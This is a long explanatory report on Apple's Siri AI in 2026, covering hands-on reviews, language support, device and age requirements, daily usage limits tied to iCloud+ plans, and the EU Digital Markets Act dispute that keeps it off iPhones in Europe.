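The successes had a lot to do with convenience. Identifying the ship took about five seconds, because holding down the iPhone's camera button opens Siri's camera mode directly. ChatGPT might well have named the ship too, but Viticci estimated that it would have taken 20 to 30 seconds, because he would have had to take the picture, start a conversation and upload it.

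Many of the failures happened in Apple's own apps, where Siri AI should have the biggest advantage. Viticci also asked ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's tool for longer tasks, the question about the summer break, and in a minute it listed all the weeks his team had taken off. Siri AI reliably found recent text messages but struggled with older ones. Viticci wondered whether Apple's on-device index could handle several years of data from dozens of apps. The index may not be the cause, though, because a model that searches for the wrong words will miss an email even if the index contains it.

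The beta sometimes answered a spoken question with "Uh oh, something went wrong", then handled the same question when Viticci typed it a few seconds later. These errors seemed more common when Siri took longer to respond, so he suspected that the larger server model was causing them. He also wrote that personal context had "literally never worked" in his examples.

Viticci's verdict was more favorable by September, after Apple had had two more months to fix the software. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) still called the results "hit or miss" and the models inferior to those of the leading American labs. But he found Siri AI dramatically better than the old Siri at what people already used Siri for, while admitting that this was a low bar. He also came to value what it could do inside native apps, which are built specifically for Apple's devices and which other companies' assistants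 can't access in the same way.

He would use Siri AI only for simple general-knowledge questions. In the passages that Tsai quotes, he calls it "perfect" for checking an actor's age during a film or the meaning of a word, because the answers are quick and short. For anything harder, he would still open ChatGPT, because it reasons better and can combine that reasoning with web search.

Someone who mostly sets reminders and looks things up would get a lot from the Siri AI that Viticci describes, but someone who wants an assistant to research a holiday or work through a long list of tasks would not. Viticci has also been using unusually capable tools, so what disappoints him may be adequate for someone who has only used the old Siri.

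Some of the failures come from limits Apple set. According to MacStories' *Posts tagged with "Siri AI"*, requests in ordinary language work only in defined areas such as calendars, reminders and messages. In other kinds of apps, users generally have to use a set phrase that names the app. In November Apple showed developers how to write "skills", instructions that let Siri chain up to 32 steps. Skills could eventually handle a request like the framed screenshot, but developers can't release apps with them until the spring.

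### David Pogue's 125 requests

In September, Pogue ran a larger test on the final English release, with 125 requests ranging from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me ..." In Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), Jason Snell summarizes the outcome as "some surprising successes and a few failures". Snell thinks the failures show what Apple should work on next, especially connecting Siri to more apps, including Health.

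*Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone* (Christoffel, 2026) reports on the same test. If the "100+" in the headline counts successes, at least 80 percent of the requests worked. But it may just be a round number, and a headline is weak evidence for a success rate.

In *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, Pogue (2026) goes through his Siri history from a Wednesday evening to the following Thursday evening, when he flew from New York to Austin for a festival. Twelve of the fourteen requests worked.

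Seven of the fourteen depended on his own data, and six of those succeeded. Siri found his flight time, his hotel membership number and an email about his wife's festival registration. It worked out from his photos which barbecue restaurant they had visited on an earlier trip to Austin. It also found an email in which the man due to interview him had mentioned working as a political producer at CNN.

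The exception was a photo of Pogue with Tim Cook, Apple's former chief executive. Siri said there was none in Pogue's library, although it found photos of him at Apple Park, the company's headquarters. Siri probably missed the photo because Pogue had never labeled Cook's face in the Photos app.

In the other failure, Pogue was hungry between two events and asked for the closest food of any kind. Siri directed him to a Farmer's Fridge about 450 feet away, which turned out to be a vending machine inside a locked federal building. A tester who checked only the distance on a map would have counted the answer as correct.

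Pogue's log shows that personal context can work repeatedly in real situations, including at a hotel desk with a queue of people waiting. But twelve out of fourteen is not a fair estimate of how often Siri AI works, because he deliberately chose a busy day that would show its potential. By then he had also used it all summer and presumably knew which requests suited it.

That seems to conflict with Viticci's report that it had never worked for him, but the two accounts could both be accurate. The simplest explanation is that Apple improved the software between July and September. Their requests also differed. Much of what Pogue wanted was recent or had a distinctive name attached, while Viticci was looking for a passing mention in a newsletter from the year before.

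### Other reviews and early complaints

A reviewer at Cult of Mac tested whether Siri AI worked on requests that Apple hadn't picked. Using the first developer beta, he repeated the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's June presentation with questions about his own messages and plans. Siri AI handled nearly all of them as well as it did Apple's examples. This is good evidence that Apple hadn't staged the demonstrations, although these tests covered only the kinds of task Apple had chosen.

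Comparisons with other assistants were also fairly positive. In *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, Bhutani (2026) judged the June beta imperfect but "off to a solid start". *The New Siri AI*, another review from the beta period, found it good enough to replace other chatbots for everyday use. Andrew Cunningham was less excited in the Ars Technica review that Tsai quotes. He found the new Siri so similar to Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI answers that it was hardly worth remarking on. He took this as a sign of how far behind Apple had been and how much it had caught up.

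After the release, some people complained that Siri AI was slow. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, called it "really capable" but waited several seconds for it to pause audio, which he thought should be instant. *Siri AI is live, and a lot of people are still waiting* (MacDailyNews, 2026) also mentions slow replies, along with odd behavior on the Apple Watch and failed requests that the old Siri would have handled.

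One commenter there asked Siri for an address a friend had texted him in May. Siri offered to send the friend a message containing his question. When he asked for his "finances" note, Siri said he had none, though a note called "Finances 2026" was at the top of his list.

Both mistakes look like ones the old Siri would make, since it relied much more on fixed patterns of words. Many people were still on the waiting list that week, so this reader may not have had Siri AI yet. If he did, the second mistake is serious, because even an ordinary keyword search would have found the note. The other two commenters were mostly satisfied.

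User complaints and technology reviews can show what goes wrong with Siri AI, but not how often, because the people who write them are not a representative sample. Most also describe software older than 27.2, the update that gave Siri more personal data to search.

### What could differ in the new languages

All of these tests were in English, apart from a few words of Italian, so they don't show whether Siri understands French or Korean as well as English. Speakers of those languages can reasonably expect the same Siri app and the same connections to Apple's apps, except for the few features that Apple limits to certain languages.

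Viticci's request about a route to Rome gives limited evidence of how Siri AI handles other languages. Months before Apple promised Italian, he noted that Siri AI "didn't mind" his mix of Italian and English, and pointed out that large language models are inherently good at multiple languages. But the request he published was in English, except for place names and the word "Autostrada" (motorway). He also typed it, so it didn't test Siri's speech recognition.

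A November test in Italian, which Siri AI doesn't support, went much worse. MacStories tried Siri Recap, the Apple Watch feature that summarizes conversations, and advised against using it in an unsupported language "unless you're looking for some laughs".

The way Siri Recap works suggests why. The iPhone first transcribes the recording, then an on-device model condenses the transcript to less than half its length. If the phone treats Italian speech as English, the model has only a nonsensical transcript to summarize. Apple supports the five new languages, so Siri AI should not fail this badly in any of them, but the example shows that a speech recognition error can ruin every later step, however good the model is.

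Speech recognition may be a weak point even in English, where *The New Siri AI* found Apple's dictation "a bit behind". Apple's improved dictation model works only in English, so if Siri uses it to understand spoken requests, speakers of the new languages still have the older version.

Names could also cause trouble. Japanese names that sound the same can have different characters, and names with the same characters can have different pronunciations. When Pogue said "Send this to Nicki", Siri had to match one spoken name to one contact. The equivalent request in Japanese may leave Siri with several possible contacts.

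Language models also tend to do best in English, because their training data usually contains more English than any other language. French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish all have plenty of written text, so the difference is likely to be smaller than for a language like Icelandic. It could still matter in longer requests, where the model has to interpret several conditions and choose the right tools.

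Users' own data may also be in a different language from their requests. The woman in Montreal might ask in French about an appointment that her dentist confirmed in English. To find the email, Siri has to match "rendez-vous chez le dentiste" with "dental appointment". An index that matches by meaning could do this in principle, but English speakers whose messages are all in English don't test this ability.

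Apple's own evaluation compared the new server model with the old one in the same language, and the new model led by a similar margin in every language group. This is encouraging, because it suggests that Apple didn't improve English at the expense of the others. But the evaluation doesn't show how the languages compare with each other. If the old model was better in English than in Japanese, the new one could beat it equally in both and still be better in English.

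### A fair comparison of the six languages

To find out whether Siri AI works equally well in all six languages, a tester would need to give it the same tasks in each one, using the same iPhone model and software, with equivalent messages, emails, photos and calendar events on each phone. Native speakers should write the requests from a description of each task, because a literal translation from English may sound unnatural.

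LUCA's request in Japanese, to copy a week's weather forecast into a note, would make a good task because Siri has to understand the request and move information from one place to another, and the finished note is easy to check. The tester should decide before starting what counts as success, because otherwise people will disagree about whether Siri passed on tasks like the vending machine.

Testers should both speak and type each request. If Siri AI did as well in Korean as in English with typed requests but worse with spoken ones, the likely cause would be speech recognition. If it did worse in Korean with both, the problem would more likely be the model, the search or the app action. Repeating the requests would also help, because Viticci got two different answers about the same singer.

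The number of tasks matters too. *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini the same 10 questions* (Grabham, 2026) and *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions* (Grabham, 2026), both in Stuff, used a sensible format, but ten questions are far too few to measure a difference between languages. If Siri AI completed 80 percent of ten tasks, the margin of error would be roughly 25 percentage points either way. With 125 tasks, as in Pogue's test, it would be about 7 points, and with 300 it would be under 5.

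## Device, age and daily usage limits

Someone who speaks one of the six languages may still be unable to use Siri AI, because Apple restricts it by device and age. Apple has also announced daily limits on requests that need its server models. The device requirement probably excludes the most people. Anurag Rana, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, estimated that more than half of iPhones do not support Apple Intelligence, according to TechRepublic's *Siri AI Supported Devices*.

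### Supported devices and the advanced model

Siri AI needs the same hardware as the rest of Apple Intelligence. Apple's requirements page from early November lists the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max as the oldest supported phones, and Macs with Apple's M1 chip as the oldest supported Macs. TechRepublic's list of Siri AI devices is the same, except that it lacks products Apple has released since, such as the iPhone Duo.

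A smaller group of newer devices can also run AFM 3 Core Advanced, the 20-billion-parameter model that Apple keeps in flash storage. Apple's page doesn't name this model, but it has a separate entry for newer devices on which Apple Intelligence takes up to 14 GB of storage, compared with up to 8 GB on other phones, tablets and computers. The extra 6 GB is roughly what the larger model would need, since 20 billion parameters take up 5 GB at two bits each.

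In August, MacRumors' *Which iPhones Support Every iOS 27 Feature?* (2026) found that only the iPhone 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max and Air supported every new Siri AI feature, and all three are in the 14 GB group. This is further evidence for the right-hand column below, which is a fairly safe inference.

| | Runs Siri AI | Probably also runs the advanced on-device model |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, all iPhone 16 models and later, Air, Duo | 17 Pro models and later, Air, Duo |
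| iPad | Models with M1 or later; iPad mini with A17 Pro or A20 Pro | M4 or later with at least 12 GB of memory |
| Mac | M1 or later; MacBook Neo | M3 or later with at least 12 GB of memory |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, SE 3, each with a supported iPhone | None |
| Vision Pro | All models | M5 model |
| Storage needed | Up to 8 GB (1.5 GB on the watch) | Up to 14 GB |

Some recent devices are missing from the right-hand column. The standard iPhone 17 came out alongside the 17 Pro but doesn't qualify, and neither does the MacBook Neo, a low-priced laptop with an iPhone chip. The 8 GB version of the M3 MacBook Air, which Apple sold in 2024, has too little memory.

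Gizbot's *Apple Intelligence Requirements* reports that Craig Federighi said in June that Apple's most powerful on-device model would bring "expressive voices and more advanced dictation". So far this mainly benefits English speakers, because the improved dictation works only in English and the voice settings may too.

### Four owners

A standard iPhone 15 can run iOS 27.2 but keeps the older Siri. A new Apple Watch wouldn't change that, because the watch needs a supported iPhone.

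The iPhone 15 Pro runs Siri AI in all six languages, but the iPhone 15, which Apple released on the same day in 2023, does not, probably because it has 6 GB of memory and the 15 Pro has 8 GB. The 15 Pro doesn't get the expressive voices or the improved dictation, however.

An iPhone 17 Pro gets both the improved dictation and the voice settings, at least in English, but with up to 14 GB less free storage. In Korean, it lacks the improved dictation and possibly the voice settings, so its Siri AI is much the same as the 15 Pro's.

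The M1 Mac is the oldest of the four devices, released in 2020, nearly three years before the iPhone 15. But even the cheapest version had 8 GB of memory, and it runs Siri AI without the advanced model. Someone who owns both can therefore use Siri AI on the Mac but not on the phone. In the European Union, the Mac is the only one of the four on which Siri AI works.

### The age limit

Children under 13 cannot use Siri AI, even on a supported device. In its usage terms, Apple says only that some Apple Intelligence features may have age restrictions, which may vary by region, and that it can change them at any time. The terms do not include a specific age or a reason.

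US privacy law is probably one reason Siri AI excludes children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, and Siri AI draws on messages, emails and photos. But the law doesn't require Apple to exclude children, because Apple could ask parents for consent. Apple may also prefer not to offer children open-ended conversations with an assistant that is still in beta.

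The cutoff could be higher in some countries. South Korea, for example, requires a parent's consent for children under 14, so a 13-year-old there might not have the same access as one in Japan.

### What counts toward the daily limits

A request handled on the phone costs Apple almost nothing because it uses the owner's chip and battery, but a request to a server model uses processor time that Apple has to provide, possibly to many people at once. Apple's finance chief, Kevan Parekh, said on the 2 November earnings call that the cost of these servers appears in the expenses of the company's services business (Quintet, 2026, *Apple Plans Paid Expanded Access for Heavier Siri AI Cloud Use*).

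Apple says the limits are "to ensure a high-quality, reliable experience for everyone". Cost is presumably another reason, although Apple doesn't mention it there.

The limits cover much more than Siri. The blogger Hackett (2026), in *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+*, quotes the list that Apple published on 16 November:

- Siri AI
- the photo-editing tools Clean Up, Extend and Spatial Reframing, and the image generator Image Playground
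- Apple's server models in Shortcuts, its app for automating tasks
- other companies' apps that use Apple's models in Private Cloud Compute

Apple adds that the list is incomplete. On its product page, for instance, Apple also warns of possible limits on Write with Siri.

Each device has a separate daily limit for each category of feature. Making pictures in Image Playground shouldn't count toward the Siri limit, and someone with an iPhone and a Mac has a separate allowance on each.

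*Apple Intelligence is no longer unlimited* (Khan, 2026) explains that users who reach the Siri limit get a notification and can still make everyday requests, such as setting a timer or texting a contact. Apple pauses what it calls "advanced requests", such as asking Siri to text someone an address and say when to leave home. These requests are the main reason to want Siri AI, so for the rest of the day the user has something closer to the old Siri.

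The allowance resets around midnight, and unused requests don't carry over. Khan adds that travelers' resets follow the time zone of their Apple Account's region. Someone from Tokyo visiting New York in winter would get a new allowance at 10 a.m.

Apple has not published how many Siri AI requests a user gets, so users can't tell in advance how many advanced requests a day will be too many. It describes the limit as "generous" and says that limits may vary with the complexity of the request and the demand on its systems. There may be no fixed number, because a request that involves several searches takes more server time than a quick question. In its usage terms, Apple also reserves the right to change the limits at any time and to slow down or suspend use that it considers unreasonable.

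### From "for a fee" to iCloud+

Apple first mentioned the limits, and a way to raise them, in June. The day after Apple's presentation, MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* (2026) reported that "most" plans of iCloud+, Apple's paid storage subscription, would include higher usage limits. In July, Tim Cook, then chief executive, spoke of "some kind of upgrade possibilities" on iCloud+, according to MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27* (2026).

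Apple then became vaguer. In September it said increased access would be available "for a fee", without giving a price or mentioning iCloud+, according to the wording quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026). Apple was still promising expanded access "for a fee in the future" when it released the 27.2 updates on 26 October. A week later John Ternus, Cook's successor, told investors that people who needed more could "purchase expanded access in the future". He connected this to iCloud+, but Quintet noted that it could still mean a top-up or an entirely new plan, so existing subscribers couldn't tell whether they would have to pay again.

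In most countries, people with an iCloud+ plan of 200 GB or more won't have to pay extra for a higher daily limit on Siri AI. Apple included the extra use in these plans in its support document of 16 November, and it is keeping their current prices. The 200 GB plan costs $2.99 a month in the US, according to Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026). People with no plan, or only the 50 GB one, will have to pay more for a higher limit. Apple has not announced a subscription for Siri AI alone.

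| Plan | Siri AI and other limited features | AFM Cloud Pro model in Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Standard limit | Not available |
| 50 GB | Standard limit | Not available |
| 200 GB | Up to 2 times the standard limit | Available |
| 2 TB | Up to 5 times | Up to 5 times the access |
| 6 TB | Up to 10 times | Up to 10 times the access |
| 12 TB | Up to 20 times | Up to 20 times the access |

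Subscribers can't convert these multiples into a number of requests without knowing the standard limit. If it were, purely for illustration, 30 advanced requests a day, the 200 GB plan would allow up to 60 and the 12 TB plan up to 600.

Free users seem to lose access to the Cloud Pro model in Shortcuts. In September, Apple listed it next to Siri AI as a feature with usage limits and did not tie it to a subscription. Under the new plan table, it requires a plan with at least 200 GB.

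Gizchina reports that a device uses its free allowance first and then draws on the subscriber's iCloud+ pool. Family members who share a plan draw on the same pool once their own allowances run out, so one heavy user could presumably leave less for the others.

Apple's wording is unclear about when the limits begin. The phrase "starting with the 27.3 release" could refer to the limits or only to the extra use for subscribers. Khan applies it to the extra use. MacRumors' *Apple Says iCloud+ Plans Will Not Include Increased Siri AI Usage* (2026) and Gizchina both report that the limits also start with that release. This fits the September document, in which Apple wrote that it would introduce limits "in the future". However, Apple's requirements page from early November already described Siri AI as "subject to daily usage limits".

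Apple added the new system to the second test version of iOS 27.3 on 16 November. As of 18 November, it had not given a date for the final release.

### Countries where iCloud+ will not raise the limit

On 17 November, MacRumors reported that iCloud+ subscribers in the UK will not get the new allowances, calling this "one notable exception". The next day, the Brazilian site TecStudio reported in *Brasil e Reino Unido ficam sem limite extra da Siri AI* (2026) that Apple's support document also excludes Brazil, South Korea and the European Union.

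Apple gives no reason for any of them, as TecStudio and AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026) point out. 9to5Mac suggested that the decision might have to do with regulators in these places, who have been in disputes with Apple. TecStudio rightly treats this as a guess.

The guess is plausible for the UK. In 2024 the consumer group Which? began a legal claim there accusing Apple of steering customers toward iCloud, and a storage plan that includes extra Siri AI use could draw the same complaint. But Apple has also faced competition cases in the United States, where subscribers will get the extra use.

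The exclusions affect many speakers of the new languages, since most Portuguese speakers live in Brazil and most Korean speakers live in South Korea. Once the limits begin, someone in Seoul who pays for a 12 TB plan will have the same Siri AI allowance as someone who pays nothing. Japan, Mexico and Canada are not excluded, so someone in Montreal with a 200 GB plan could get up to twice the standard limit.

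## Why Siri AI is missing from iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch in the European Union

In the European Union, Siri AI works on the Mac and the Vision Pro but not on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch, and the 27.2 updates did not change this. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest technology companies to let rivals work with their systems. The European Commission, which enforces the law, says nothing in it stops Apple from launching Siri AI.

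| Device | Siri AI in the EU | Does the DMA's rule on access for rivals cover its operating system? |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | No | Yes |
| iPad | No | Yes |
| Apple Watch | No | No, but Siri AI on the watch needs an iPhone that has it |
| Mac | Yes | No |
| Vision Pro | Yes | No |

The restriction applies in all 27 member states, but not in Switzerland, Norway or the UK. It doesn't cover most of Apple Intelligence. On iPhones and iPads in the EU, Apple still offers its new photo-editing tools, the redesigned Image Playground and new features in Safari.

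### A Parisian with an iPhone and a Mac

Suppose someone in Paris has an iPhone 17 and a MacBook Air with an M2 chip, both running the 27.2 software with the device language and Siri set to French. On the Mac, she can ask when her sister's train arrives, and Siri AI can look for the answer in her email, or in her text messages if she syncs them to the Mac. If she asks her iPhone the same question, she gets the older Siri, which can't search her messages this way.

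iPhones in the European Union lack the Siri app, Siri's camera mode and its new writing tools. Without the app, users can't reopen on their phone a conversation they started on a Mac. Switching the phone to English doesn't help, and Siri AI is missing from Apple Watch too. Siri AI also does not yet support German, even on a Mac.

The two devices may hold the same emails, messages and photos, but Siri AI can search them on only one. This is because the DMA treats their operating systems differently, not because the data on the phone is more private.

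### How Apple decides who is in the EU

The country of a person's Apple Account seems to matter more than their location. Viticci had Siri AI in Italy with an American account and the US region setting, so being in the EU does not by itself block it.

A post on Apple's developer forum, *No Siri AI in visionOS 27 with a non-US Apple ID*, is similar evidence. During the June beta, several French Vision Pro owners with French accounts could not get Siri AI on the headset, even with the language set to English and the country set to the United States. Apple had promised it on the Vision Pro in the EU, so this was probably a fault in early test software, but it suggests that the software was checking the account.

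Apple says that Apple Intelligence keeps working when people travel to other regions, so an American tourist in Paris should still have Siri AI on an iPhone. A French user probably won't get it by traveling to New York. Apple already applies this kind of rule to Visited Places, a Maps feature that remembers where the user has been. According to the German site Apfelpatient, an iPhone registered in the EU doesn't record visits even in Switzerland or the United States, because Apple goes by the account's region.

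Apple may use other signals too. In 2024 a user named Demasi tried to get features Apple offers only in the EU because of the DMA. According to OSnews, he turned off location services, inserted an Italian SIM card, set up a Wi-Fi router with Italian settings and took the phone into a basement without mobile reception. It worked after several resets, but he didn't know which steps had mattered. Apple may well use a different test for Siri AI.

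Developers in the EU can't test Siri AI in their own iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch apps, even if most of their customers live elsewhere. In the Apple forum thread *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, Noel133708 asked whether Apple could provide a remote device or another permitted way to test. An Apple engineer replied with a link to the iOS interoperability request form, which companies use to ask Apple to open up a feature. That doesn't obviously help a developer who just needs a device to test on.

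### The duty to give rivals equal access

The DMA applies only to particular products of companies that the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". Apple's are the App Store, Safari, iOS and iPadOS, according to the Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*. The list does not include the operating systems of the Mac or Vision Pro, so *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) treats both devices as outside the dispute.

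Siri isn't on the list either, but Article 6(7) doesn't require it to be. If any of Apple's own services can use a feature of iOS, Apple must let other companies' services use it too, effectively and free of charge. The law calls this interoperability. Siri AI relies on iOS features to search messages and act in other apps, so Apple must open those features to other companies.

For example, the woman in Paris might prefer Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. As an ordinary iPhone app, Le Chat can't search her text messages to find her sister's train. If Apple launched Siri AI on iPhones in the EU, it would have to offer Mistral an equivalent way to search those messages with her permission.

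The European Commission explains that Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take steps to protect the integrity of its system if they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and it can justify them. Apple could presumably require Mistral to pass a security check, but keeping the feature entirely for itself would be much harder to justify.

The Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DMA, or up to 20 percent for repeated breaches. Apple's sales were about $416 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, so 10 percent would be roughly $42 billion. In practice the Commission has fined far less than the maximum. Its April 2025 DMA fine against Apple, over App Store rules, was €500 million.

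### The correction about the Apple Watch

Apple originally said Siri AI would be available on the Apple Watch in the EU. Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates* quotes the first version of Apple's 8 June statement, in which Apple promised it on "macOS 27, visionOS 27, and watchOS 27".

Apple corrected this within hours. *Regulators refusing to engage* (Lung, 2026) still listed only iPhones and iPads as excluded. By 03:10 UTC on 9 June, Bloomberg's updated version of the story, *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won't Engage* (2026), had added Apple Watches.

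Siri AI is missing from Apple Watch in the EU for a technical reason. It needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI, and no iPhone in the EU has it. The first version was probably based on the fact that the DMA's rule doesn't cover watchOS, without accounting for the watch's dependence on the phone.

The earlier claim that EU users would get Siri AI on Apple Watch persisted for weeks in some places. Engadget's *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (2026) carries a correction from 9 June, but The Next Web's *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* still repeated the claim in July. Apple's Irish product page now describes Siri AI as "not initially available" on all three excluded systems.

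### Apple's case

In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple objects to what it calls regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the law. Apple says launching Siri AI would immediately oblige it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device". Another company's assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases, open files and act in any app, without the user being able to follow what it was doing.

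Apple's main worry is that attackers could hijack such an assistant. The company points out that security researchers have already made AI systems steal passwords and photos, and permanently change files and account settings. Apple can build protections into Siri AI, but it has much less control over what another company's assistant does with a user's messages.

Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent, through which other assistants could safely use the same capabilities as Siri AI. Apple does not explain how the agent would work. Bloomberg reports that the proposal would have limited the data assistants could access, so perhaps Le Chat would request the train time from the agent and receive only the relevant message.

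Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and roll out the agent gradually over 18 months. Apple says the Commission rejected this plan and all its other proposals, but does not describe the others.

The security risk is real, but Siri AI is exposed to the same kind of attack. Apple already lets Mac owners in the EU give other companies' apps access to everything on the disk. A phone may need stricter rules, since people use it to pay and confirm their identity. Still, Apple's policy on the Mac shows it can accept this kind of access when the user chooses to grant it.

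### The Commission's reply

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to an Associated Press report carried by the Florida radio station WOKV. He confirmed "a few contacts" with Apple but said the company had been "simply unable" to develop solutions that met EU privacy and security standards, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. The Commission also told Neowin that Apple must give other companies access to features equivalent to its own (*EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU*, 2026).

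The European Commission says in its Q&A that Apple offered no lawful plan for giving rivals access and simply asked for "an exemption from the law of 18+ months". The Commission considers such an exemption illegal. It says it is not up to Apple to decide who gets to innovate, and argues that the exemption could have strengthened Apple's position in the AI market before rivals had a chance to compete.

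Apple says it offered solutions, while the Commission says Apple offered nothing that complied. Both are probably describing the same plan, which Apple calls a gradual rollout and the Commission calls an exemption. Under this plan, iPhone owners would have had Siri AI while other assistants waited up to 18 months for some or all of the same access.

It is less clear whether the Commission would accept Trusted System Agent if it were ready at launch. The Q&A doesn't mention the agent by name. If the Commission objects only to the delay, Apple could solve the problem by finishing the agent before it launches Siri AI. If the Commission also thinks the agent would give rivals too little, Apple would have to redesign it.

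### Rivals and consumers

An 18-month head start could matter a great deal to a company like Mistral. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank that supports equal access for rival AI services, points out that people generally carry only one phone. An assistant that can't work properly on that phone has no other good way to reach the phone's owner. Bruegel also prefers rules that apply in advance, because ordinary antitrust cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. By then, people might have years of conversations stored in Siri and little reason to switch.

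Some of the companies that want access are large. Apfelpatient cites a 2024 Apple white paper that says Meta, the owner of Facebook, used the DMA to request access to iPhone Mirroring, a feature that shows and controls an iPhone on a Mac. Meta earns most of its money from targeted advertising, so some users might reasonably not want its assistant reading their messages. The Commission says nobody would have to allow this, but many people don't read permission requests carefully enough for that choice to protect them.

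Markeviciute (2026), a columnist critical of the DMA, argues that the Siri AI delay has turned the DMA into a consumer issue, and asks what measurable benefits the law has brought. The European Commission can offer one figure, from Mozilla, which reported that use of its Firefox browser on iPhones rose by about 100 percent in France and Germany after the DMA required Apple to let people choose a browser. That is a real change in behavior, but Firefox had few iPhone users before the change, and Apple didn't withhold Safari in the meantime, as it has Siri AI.

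Consumers in the EU have so far gone without Siri AI and gained nothing in return. Developers of other assistants haven't benefited either, because Article 6(7) entitles them only to what Apple's own services can use. As long as Apple keeps Siri AI off iPhones in the EU, Mistral has no claim to the same abilities there. A reader commenting on 9to5Mac's *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU* (2026) suggested that Apple should charge less for iPhones in the EU if they do less.

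### Whether the law stops the launch

The DMA allows Apple to launch Siri AI on iPhones if it gives rivals equal access. Apple doesn't need the Commission's permission first, so it could release Siri AI with whatever access it considered sufficient and defend that choice if the Commission opened a case.

The Commission is therefore right that Apple made the decision, but Apple is also right that the law caused the delay, because building secure access for other assistants takes time and mistakes could be expensive. Apple's stronger claim, that the Commission demands almost unlimited access without essential protections, is harder to accept.

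The best evidence on why Siri AI is missing from these devices in the EU is a decision about Google. The European Commission ordered Google to give competing AI services equal access to Android, according to *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, published on 16 July 2026. The Commission says the decision covers 11 features. BTW Media reports that they include voice activation, information about what is happening on the device, and actions across apps.

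Five of these are "restricted features", which assistants can use only after passing a certification scheme that Google runs, according to Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Keeping the Gate* (2026). If the Commission accepted a similar scheme from Apple, access would be far from unlimited.

However, the April draft had ruled out this kind of flexibility for Google, according to Wolters Kluwer. Only that stricter draft was public when Apple published its statement in June, so Apple's complaint was more reasonable then than it would be now.

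The timing of the Google decision helps Apple's argument. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes, more than a year after the decision, and can keep offering Gemini on Android phones in the meantime. Apple asked for 18 months on what look like similar terms, and the Commission called the request illegal.

The two cases differ. Gemini was already on phones in the EU when the Commission opened proceedings in January 2026, and Google's deadline is part of a binding decision that also specifies what it must build. Apple wanted to launch something new on its own schedule. That may justify treating the companies differently, but it means Android owners in Paris can use Gemini now while iPhone owners wait for Siri AI.

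The Commission could open the same kind of proceeding for Siri AI. It takes six months and ends with a list of measures, without any fine. The Commission opened one for Apple in September 2024 to make iPhones work better with other companies' watches and headphones. But in early July MacRumors (2026) reported that an official had contrasted Apple's case with Google's, where changes to Android had led to a formal consultation.

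### Why Japan is different

Japan also has a law that makes Apple share iPhone features with rivals, yet Apple launched Siri AI there in English in September and in Japanese in October. The law, usually called the Mobile Software Competition Act, took full effect on 18 December 2025 and applies to Apple and Google. Much like Article 6(7), it requires them to let other companies' apps use operating system functions as effectively as their own apps do.

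Japan's exceptions are broader. A company can refuse access if this is necessary for cybersecurity or to protect users' information or minors, and no less restrictive measure would work. Article 6(7) of the DMA refers only to the integrity of the system and its features. Apple's privacy argument therefore has a clearer legal basis in Japan, although Apple would still have to show that refusing access was necessary.

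Apple's financial risk is also smaller in Japan, where fines are 20 percent of the relevant sales in the country, while the Commission can base a fine on Apple's worldwide sales.

Apple has made one change in Japan that directly helps other assistants. Since iOS 26.2, released in December 2025, iPhone owners there have been able to set the side button to open another company's voice assistant. This saves a few taps, but it doesn't let the assistant search messages or act in other apps the way Siri AI can.

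Apple's launch of Siri AI in Japan shows that it will offer the feature under at least one law that requires equal access. Apple hasn't explained why it treats Japan differently, so Japan's broader exceptions and smaller fines are only likely reasons. Japan's regulator could still object to Apple's approach, because the law doesn't require approval before a launch.

### From June to December 2026

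Relations between the two sides improved slightly over the summer. In late June, Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, spoke by phone with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. A spokesperson called it "a constructive exchange on topics of common interest", according to Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook*. Reuters also noted that Europe accounted for nearly 27 percent of Apple's sales in its last fiscal year. That figure includes countries outside the EU, but Apple still has a strong reason to find a solution.

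Apple also softened its language. In June, Craig Federighi accused regulators of a "refusal to engage constructively". On 26 October, when the 27.2 updates came out, the Apple announcement quoted by Tsai said the company was "working constructively with the EU in an attempt to find a path forward". This suggests talks were continuing, but Apple did not promise a result or a date.

Apple had already used the same words on 13 October, when it said that its new smart home hub, HomeView, would not be available in the EU because Siri AI isn't available on iOS there. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026) reports this and gives the hub's US price as $299. HomeView went on sale in eight countries on 13 November. The dispute now costs Apple HomeView sales in the EU, as well as making its phones less attractive.

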